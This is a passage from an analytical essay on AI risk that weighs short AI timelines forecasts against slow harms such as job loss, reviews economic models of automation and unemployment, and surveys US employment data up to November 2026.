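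El Louadi mainly disputes the intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. El Louadi objects that nobody has seen this happen in the sixty years since. He writes that human researchers came up with every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025, and that progress has become more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on a widely used knowledge test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

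The test scores are weak evidence, because gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum of 100%. The historical argument has also quickly become dated. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) draws on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR thought that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. AI is now contributing substantially to its own development, though not through the fully independent process Good described.

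The line between observable and speculative harms is less clear than El Louadi's table suggests. The figure of 300 million jobs "at risk" is also a forecast, because it counts jobs that people might lose. Researchers can count the layoffs that have already happened, but a claim about hundreds of millions of future ones needs the same sort of argument as any other prediction about AI. The evidence for job loss is still better than the evidence for a hostile superintelligence.

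Environmental harm can also be real without being catastrophic. The International Energy Agency, for instance, considers fears that AI will accelerate climate change overstated.

### The timing argument

Slow harms may not have time to become catastrophic before AI changes everything else. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without any AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

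The perfect storm in Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't hit until 2040. If the forecast is right, AI that outperforms every expert could have existed for more than twelve years by then. It might have solved the problems that were building up or killed everyone, and in either case the slow harms wouldn't have decided the outcome. Someone who believes this could care a lot about unemployment and still spend their career trying to prevent a takeover by superintelligence.

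Lifland and colleagues reached their dates in several ways. From METR's figures, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, even without further acceleration. Extending engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

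These forecasts weaken the case for a catastrophe from data centres more than the case for one from job loss. Carbon dioxide warms the planet gradually, however fast software improves. But AI that beats experts at virtually everything could automate all office work, as Lifland and colleagues note, so mass unemployment might arrive at the same time as the technology that was supposed to come first. The timing argument works best for jobs if AI Futures is right about fast progress in the laboratory and Narayanan is right that workplaces will change slowly. That combination is awkward, because Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two views can cause confusion.

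One reply is that the forecasts may be wrong. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the same three forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much", but the group revised them sharply less than three months later.

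This record is a good reason not to rely on a particular year, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are too early. The latest surprise was that progress had been faster than expected. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group inferred in November. But METR's estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

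Even if the forecast is right, the timing argument lowers the estimated risk from slow harms, but not to zero. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of outperforming experts before 2028, which is the middle of the range, and slow harms would have a 2% chance of causing a collapse if they had decades to build up, and no chance otherwise. The risk is then 50% × 2%, or 1%. A deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues urgently recommend, would give slow harms more time and raise the figure towards 2%.

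The other reply is that a society in turmoil would handle superintelligence worse. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Governments would find such an agreement harder to negotiate while dealing with riots at home, and a leader facing mass unemployment might be reluctant to restrain an industry that was still growing. Narayanan is in the opposite camp, but his slides for a talk, in *AI as Normal Technology*, similarly describe protecting democracy and labour markets as among the best defences against catastrophic risks. On this view, unemployment is a risk factor, and a short timeline makes dealing with it more urgent.

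Turmoil could also help by provoking the kind of backlash that Jedlička describes, because angry voters might force the slowdown that safety researchers have failed to get. Narayanan expects a stronger backlash if AI researchers simply accept that machines will take over their work.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think that warnings about extinction are themselves harmful. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial, and its title sums up the common reply that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Sinha (2026) made a similar complaint to *Nature*'s in September 2026, writing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public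 debate about AI that month.

El Louadi describes three ways this might cause damage. Governments could spend money and attention on rules for machines that don't exist. Large companies could present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe, and so escape privacy and competition law. And the public could come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. All three are plausible, but he doesn't measure any of them.

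Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related claim about public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

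Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's ability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Whatever they had read, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and job losses were among their main concerns.

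One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Once corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

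The study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people worrying about their jobs. It can't show what years of such coverage would do, and it doesn't test El Louadi's greatest fear, that concern about extinction will crowd out other risks in parliaments and research agencies. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but parliaments have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets. Testing for this effect would require tracking laws, grants and staff.

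Warning about extinction may not be a very effective way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about harms close to them, such as losing work. If so, people who want governments to prepare for superintelligence may do better to talk about jobs as well.

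### Where the positions part

Most of these disagreements are about causes and predictions. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break podcast guests' arguments into premises and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other, though podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts. On jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the basic disagreements and causal claims another 38%, while present facts accounted for less than 8%. On existential risk, forecasts and causal claims together made up about two-thirds. In one comparison, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the economy will correct the damage by itself and whether a few people will take most of the gains.

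The positions in this section and the accumulative hypothesis give different answers to these questions:

1. How fast will employers replace people with AI, and will enough new work appear in time?
2. If millions of people lose their incomes, do governments usually fall, or do they adapt?
3. How much will data centres add to global warming, and can water and electricity supplies keep up with them?
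4. When will AI outperform the best human experts, and how quickly will the rest of the economy change after that?
5. Would mass unemployment make governments less able to control advanced AI, or more willing to restrain it?
6. After a worldwide collapse, what would stop the survivors from rebuilding?

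## How automation could cause a collapse in employment and income

Most people live on wages, their own or a family member's. AI that could do most paid work would therefore threaten their income even if it made the economy much richer.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of this kind in May 2025. He told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He considered it quite possible that medicine would cure cancer and the economy would grow by 10% a year while a fifth of people had no job.

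The first part of the forecast could come true without the second. If people who would have become junior analysts quickly find other work, half the entry-level jobs could disappear while unemployment barely rises. Amodei sells the technology, and he says critics accuse him of hyping it. Warning that a product could put a fifth of the country out of work seems unlikely to win over the public, though it might appeal to employers who want a smaller payroll.

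Amodei's emphasis has since changed several times (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and get about ten times as much done. A month later he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts to prevent them. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. His view is compatible with the later years of Amodei's forecast, which runs to 2030, but not with the earliest.

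### What the economists signed

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published an open letter. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the letter's organisers. Two days later, the letter had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

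In the four-sentence letter, the signatories say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name large-scale job displacement as a possible risk and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit. They say that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to study these changes and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

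Before that last sentence, the letter describes only what may or could happen. It gives no unemployment figure, no probability and no date by which jobs would go. It doesn't recommend a particular tax or law, or mention political breakdown or the collapse of civilisation. The letter is good evidence that many leading economists think large job losses are a possibility worth preparing for, but not that they expect them.

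Axios attributes the broad support to the letter's brevity and vagueness. Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who disagree on much of economic policy, both signed it. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu signed because he thinks the pursuit of AGI is in practice a plan to displace people from meaningful work. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that the letter asks policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Korinek counters, in a statement published with the letter, that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years.

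### When automation reduces the demand for workers

Automation has been replacing workers for more than two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) offers an explanation that also shows how that could change. It treats production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. An accountant's tasks, for example, might include entering invoices, looking for errors and advising clients.

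Automation has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. Through the displacement effect, machines take over tasks people used to do, so workers receive a smaller share of the economy's income. Through the productivity effect, production gets cheaper, so firms can sell more and customers have money left for other things. This makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. A separate process, reinstatement, creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. For instance, software took over much of the arithmetic in accounting, but people then had to design and maintain the software.

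The condition for a fall in demand follows from a simple identity:

total wages = labour's share of output × output

A hypothetical economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them to workers. If automation cuts labour's share of output from 60% to 54%, output has to rise above 111 units for total wages to grow. If it rises only to 105, workers get 56.7 units, and the demand for labour has fallen even though the economy is richer. If new tasks then bring labour's share back to 58%, workers get 60.9 units and are better off than at the start.

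Demand for labour falls when displacement is stronger than the productivity effect and reinstatement combined. Mediocre automation, which economists call "so-so" automation, can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation. A chatbot that is barely cheaper than a call-centre worker replaces the worker just as a brilliant one would, but creates very little new wealth to spend elsewhere.

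The productivity effect also depends on how much more customers will buy. In Amodei's example of a worker who gets ten times as much done, employment stays level only if people buy ten times as much of the product, which is more plausible for software than for tax returns.

Reinstatement isn't guaranteed either. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had accelerated, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth had weakened. They published this before modern chatbots existed, so chatbots can't explain the slowdown.

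*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) similarly finds that the balance between displacement and new tasks, more than the power of the technology, determines whether automation causes mass unemployment. The simulation can't show which outcome is realistic, because the strength of the link between displacement and new tasks had to be assumed. People who seem to disagree about jobs may also be talking about different parts of this balance, since AI could both destroy many jobs and create many. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about employment, only 37% of the pairs were contradictory, compared with 82% for existential risk.

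### When machines can do nearly everything

Reinstatement protects workers only if people are better than machines at the new tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens when they no longer are. It divides work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in a job description. Teaching a class, for instance, involves recalling theories, making slides and reading students' expressions. Writing instructions for AI systems was a new job, but it was made up of old pieces, such as deciding what you want and checking whether you got it. If machines can do all the pieces, they can do the new jobs too, and the fact that past automation created new jobs is no longer a reason to expect work for people.

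In their model, wages can fall long before that point. Let *K* be the amount of work that the economy's machines can do, *L* the amount that people can do, and *Φ* the share of tasks that machines are able to do. The machines spread themselves over the automated tasks and the people over the rest. Labour is scarcer than capital, and earns more, as long as

*K*/*Φ* > *L*/(1 − *Φ*), which is the same as *Φ* < *K*/(*K* + *L*)

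If machine capacity (*K*) equals labour (*L*), people lose their advantage once machines can do half of all tasks. If *K* is ten times *L*, people keep their advantage until machines can do about 91% of tasks.

As *Φ* rises, wages first rise because the economy becomes more productive, then fall because the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they drop by about 85%, back to where they would be in an economy with no machines, even though there are still tasks that only people can do. Decades of rising wages alongside automation therefore don't rule out a sudden fall.

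Investment is the main thing that counteracts the fall in wages. Building more machines makes workers relatively scarce again and pushes wages up, so the outcome depends on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate AGI arriving after 20 years and after 5, the range that Hinton gave in 2023. Output grows up to ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In a milder scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, such as office work, but many others remain hard to automate. Wages also collapse in this scenario, then recover once investment has caught up. If enough tasks are very hard to automate, wages can keep rising forever.

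The model makes two simplifications that matter here. First, wages fall until everyone has work, so nobody is unemployed. Real countries have minimum wages and benefits, and people have rent to pay, so many people whose work had lost most of its value would end up without a job. Second, a single typical household does all the work and owns all the machines, so it gets richer even as its wages collapse. In reality, most people own little capital and would lose their wages without gaining much from the machines.

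In the most extreme economic forecast, the world produces more than ever, but many people have no means of paying for the goods. There would be enough for everyone, unlike after a failed harvest or a war, and the problem would be distributing it. A society could also choose to reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after machines could do every job.

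### How job losses become unemployment

The task model describes the demand for labour, but an unemployment rate also depends on how quickly people move between jobs. Let *s* be the share of employed people who lose their job each month, *f* the share of unemployed people who find one, and *u* the unemployment rate. Unemployment is stable when as many people enter it as leave it, so *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*. Rearranging gives

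*u* = *s*/(*s* + *f*)

If 1.5% of workers lose their jobs each month and 27% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at about 5%. If job losses rise to 2.5% and job finding falls to 15%, it settles at about 14%, in the middle of Amodei's range. The table shows the effect of each change separately. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Monthly job loss (*s*) | Monthly job finding (*f*) | Unemployment (*u*) |
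|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 27% | 5.3% |
| 2.5% | 27% | 8.5% |
| 1.5% | 15% | 9.1% |
| 2.5% | 15% | 14.3% |

Slower rehiring alone raises unemployment by 3.8 percentage points, and extra layoffs alone raise it by 3.2. Together they raise it by 9 points, because more people are searching and each searches for longer. The average search lengthens from just under four months to almost seven. Even without extra layoffs, unemployment could reach 14% if *f* fell to 9%.

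This fits the sequence in Axios's account of Amodei's fears, in which firms stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later replace their remaining staff with AI. The first two stages produce no layoffs for the news to report. They would hit new graduates hardest, since people looking for a first job don't have one to keep.

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When the AI cost 70% of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. Layoffs accounted for about three-fifths of the lost jobs, though most of the people dismissed found work again. When the AI cost the same as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points, entirely because they hired fewer people. This illustrates how a count of layoffs could miss most of the harm. The cheaper AI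 raised unemployment less because it led firms to expand. That result depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which a simulation can't establish for a real market.

The formula leaves out people who stop looking for work, whom official statistics don't count as unemployed. It also treats *s* and *f* as fixed, when the danger is that high unemployment might make both worse.

### Falling demand

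Workers are also customers, so layoffs at one firm can reduce other firms' sales and lead to more layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why firms would go ahead even if they could see this coming. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and AI can do the same work for $30, saving the firm $70. The worker makes up 30% of the lost wage through benefits or a new job, and would have spent half of the missing $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry consists of ten equal firms, the one that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales and its competitors lose the rest, so it still gains from the replacement.

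Every other firm makes the same calculation. With these proportions and a large number of competitors, firms automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits. A promise to automate less wouldn't last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. More competition makes the problem worse, whereas a monopolist would bear the whole loss and so take it into account.

The model shows that firms won't restrain themselves, but not that the economy will spiral into depression. In the example, the saving is twice the lost sales, so some automation makes the firms better off as a group. The basic version also assumes that business owners spend none of their gains in the industry, though the problem remains if they spend some of them there. Most importantly, the effect disappears if displaced workers recover all of their lost income, and reverses if they move to better-paid jobs. Hemenway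 Falk and Tsoukalas think a full recovery is unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

Several forces work against such a collapse. If competition turns the $70 saving into lower prices, everyone who still has an income can buy more, and some of that spending will create jobs elsewhere. But lower prices do little for someone with no income. Owners may also invest their profits, which pays the people who build factories and power stations. Central banks can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending, although they have less room to do so when rates are already low.

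Governments can replace the lost income directly. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework for job losses, calls borrowing to fund income support the textbook response to a rapid rise in unemployment. It cites evidence that longer unemployment benefits in the 2008 recession and the COVID-19 pandemic helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage them from looking for work. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a universal basic income wouldn't slow automation, but it would raise everyone's standard of living. Retraining displaced workers or giving staff a share of the profits would reduce the excess automation without ending it. Of the policies they compare, only a tax on each automated task eliminates the excess, by charging each firm for the sales other firms lose when it automates.

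Lost demand is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. When an economy can produce more than people can afford to buy, the government can hand out money with relatively little risk of inflation. Paying it out on time may be harder. Many American states run unemployment benefits on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic, and only 52% of the world's population has any social protection. Anthropic warns that the United States might enter such a crisis with large deficits, which would limit how much it could borrow.

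### A shrinking tax base

Income support costs the most when wages are falling, and taxes on wages pay for much of it. Governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital, so as income moves from workers to the owners of machines, the state collects a smaller share of national income in tax while more people need its help.

In an illustrative economy with 100 units of income, workers receive 60 and pay 30% in tax, while owners receive 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 24 units. If workers instead receive 40 and owners 60, the government collects 21 units at the same tax rates.

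Amodei argues that fast growth should provide the money. In the example, the economy would have to grow by about 14% to restore the lost revenue, which would take less than two years at the 10% annual growth he imagines, though spending on the unemployed would still have risen in the meantime. Alternatively, the government could raise the tax on owners from 15% to 20% and collect 24 units again without any growth. A shrinking tax base is therefore not very worrying for a country that is willing and able to tax capital.

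Many countries would struggle to replace the tax revenue they lose to automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* uses Britain as an example. If AI replaces British analysts, their income tax disappears, but much of the profit may go to OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States. Britain could replace the revenue only by taxing those foreign profits. A poorer country with no AI industry and less influence over American companies would find this harder, and could lose its tax base without gaining any share of the new wealth.

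In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax", which would take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. Axios adds that it could eventually raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion in a year would require about $33 trillion in AI revenue, roughly the size of the American economy today. A 3% tax would therefore not support a large share of the population unless AI came to dominate the economy. In its framework, Anthropic lists stronger options, including higher capital gains taxes and a fund that owns shares in AI companies, but doesn't yet endorse any of them for the most severe scenario.

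### The loss of bargaining power

Workers can demand better pay because they can threaten to leave, but that threat is weaker when new jobs are hard to find. In the example above, leaving a job would mean almost seven months without wages instead of just under four. Employers can then offer less, and more of the economy's income goes to owners, which worsens the shortages of customers and tax revenue.

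The same reasoning applies to the state. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this idea in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison in their account of gradual disempowerment.

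This is the most worrying of the three mechanisms, because the remedies for the other two depend on political decisions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show, for instance, that no firm in their model would voluntarily share its profits with its workers, because it would bear the full cost while most of the workers' extra spending would go to competitors. Profit-sharing would need a law, and people who had lost their economic leverage might struggle to get one passed.

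Workers displaced by automation would still have some political power through the vote. Pensioners can't go on strike, yet in many democracies they have kept generous pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. Their example is only partly reassuring, since they claim support as former workers and a large working population pays for it. It also offers little reassurance to people in countries without free elections.

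Ownership could replace some of the lost leverage, because someone who owns part of the AI economy receives income from it whether or not an employer needs them. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every working-age American, which could hold shares in AI companies. It wants to start while unemployment is still around 5%, because the accounts need years to grow. It concedes that the accounts alone couldn't make up for permanent job losses that came soon.

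## What employment data show so far

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is far below the 10–20% Amodei forecast. But young people are finding it harder to get into some of the occupations where AI is most useful, and there are fewer office jobs than there would be if past growth had continued. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

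### The official figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a percentage point because people left the labour force, which includes only those who have a job or are looking for one. The labour force shrank by 178,000 that month and by a million over the year.

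A loss of 6,000 jobs is too small to distinguish from no change. A monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The three-month average is a better guide. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), puts it at 47,000 new jobs a month. He says this is enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is close to zero. Weak hiring barely affects the unemployment rate because few new people are looking for work.

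Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the November figures "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. Wage growth doesn't fit this reading very well. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to raise pay by more than that.

Recent graduates are worse off than most workers. In the latest figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 5.2% of them were unemployed and 42.5% had jobs that don't usually require a degree, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Unemployment among all degree holders aged 25 and over was 2.6% in October. The rate for recent graduates has fallen slightly from the 5.7% that the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* reported for the end of 2025, but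 it is still higher than in early 2023, when it was about 4%.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment among recent graduates from June to August 2026. They chose the summer because graduate unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. The unemployment rate didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

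Nearly all the research on AI and jobs comes from rich countries. In South Africa, about a third of the labour force was officially unemployed in 2025, for reasons that existed long before chatbots. In many other poorer countries, job losses from AI could be hard to detect because people who lose a formal job can't afford to go without work. They sell goods on the street or help on a family farm, and statisticians count them as employed.

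### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

The unemployment rate can stay the same while jobs become harder to find, if fewer workers lose theirs. For example, if the share of workers who lose their jobs each month falls from 1.5% to 1%, and the share of unemployed people who find one falls from 27% to 18%, the unemployment rate stays at 5.3%, but the average search for work lengthens from just under four months to five and a half.

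Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find that since 2022 American firms have both hired and lost fewer workers of every age. They use payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divide occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

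The data show no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), a gap that was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people in exposed jobs haven't become more likely to leave or lose them, but firms are hiring fewer young people into those jobs.

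The 19% figure is the gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, and it can arise without 19% of them losing their work. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead. Exposed jobs now employ 90 and other jobs 110, a gap of 18%, though everyone has a job. Much of the real gap could have arisen this way, since total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. That is still a poor result, because employment in every older age group grew, in one case by 11%.

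The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to separate tasks that people hand over to the AI from tasks they work on with it. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, while employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where people mostly work with the AI. One possible explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than knowledge that comes from practice.

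Compared with the country as a whole, the sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that survived the whole period. The gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August update, adds that the results have become more sensitive to the choice of method once the researchers account for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

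### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published an estimate of the shortfall in white-collar jobs among workers of all ages. As Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth of white-collar employment to the present. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. About 700,000 of the missing jobs existed in April 2023 and have since gone, and the rest would have been added if the trend had continued. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

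The result depends heavily on the choice of trend and sectors. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated twice as many missing jobs in finance, information, and professional and business services. Any such estimate also assumes that job growth would otherwise have continued at its old pace, even though the population is ageing and immigration has fallen sharply.

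Employment in what Levanon calls the white-collar core of the economy fell by 1.9% from its peak in November 2022 to early 2026, yet these sectors kept producing more, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Falling demand for their services therefore can't be the main explanation for the decline. Firms may be producing more with fewer people because AI is taking over some of the work, or because they hired too many people in 2021 and have been slowly correcting the mistake.

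In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the wider economy hardly changed. However, professional and business services have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. This category is an imperfect measure of office work because it includes cleaners and temporary staff as well as consultants, but the increase is hard to reconcile with an accelerating collapse in office jobs.

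### Studies that find little or no effect

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale asked whether the mix of occupations has changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared. One way to measure this is by the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If clerks fall from 20 to 17 of every 100 workers and nurses rise by three, that share is 3%. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, describes the first 33 months, up to August 2025, as broadly stable. But this measure doesn't account for age. If a firm replaces five junior programmers with five senior ones, the mix stays the same, so the Yale result doesn't contradict the Stanford one.

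In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, then linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. They compared workers who had started using chatbots with those who hadn't, and also used differences in how much employers encouraged chatbots. AI had changed how people spent their time at work, but not their employment, hours or pay, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects on earnings of more than about 2%. Government records are much more reliable than job advertisements or people's memories. But the surveys covered early chatbots, before AI agents were common, and surveys of people with jobs provide little evidence about people who weren't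 hired.

Peter McCrory of Anthropic made a similar argument about the United States in July 2026, in an essay that Lichtenberg describes. He found that unemployment hadn't risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. SIEPR's figures are consistent with his finding. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

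This is good evidence against mass layoffs but much weaker evidence against a hiring freeze, because statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never worked as an accountant doesn't count as an unemployed accountant. Comparisons between occupations therefore leave out people looking for their first job, who made up 778,000 of the 7.1 million unemployed Americans in October 2026.

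McCrory also points out that no occupation in the US government's database consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles. Whole occupations are therefore unlikely to disappear soon, but firms can cut staff without automating every task. If AI did 30% of accountants' work and demand stayed the same, seven accountants could do the work of ten.

Employers report little change. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms said AI had affected their number of employees, and as many reported increases as decreases. Another study that SIEPR cites found that firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. That doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because growing firms have more money to spend on new technology.

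### AI, interest rates or the end of a hiring boom?

The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many technology companies were about to reverse their pandemic hiring. Both changes affected some of the same occupations as AI. According to SIEPR, two papers find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT came out, which is too early for AI to have caused the decline.

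Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to rates but differently exposed to AI. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, the same as without the adjustment. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is hard to explain if high rates were the main cause.

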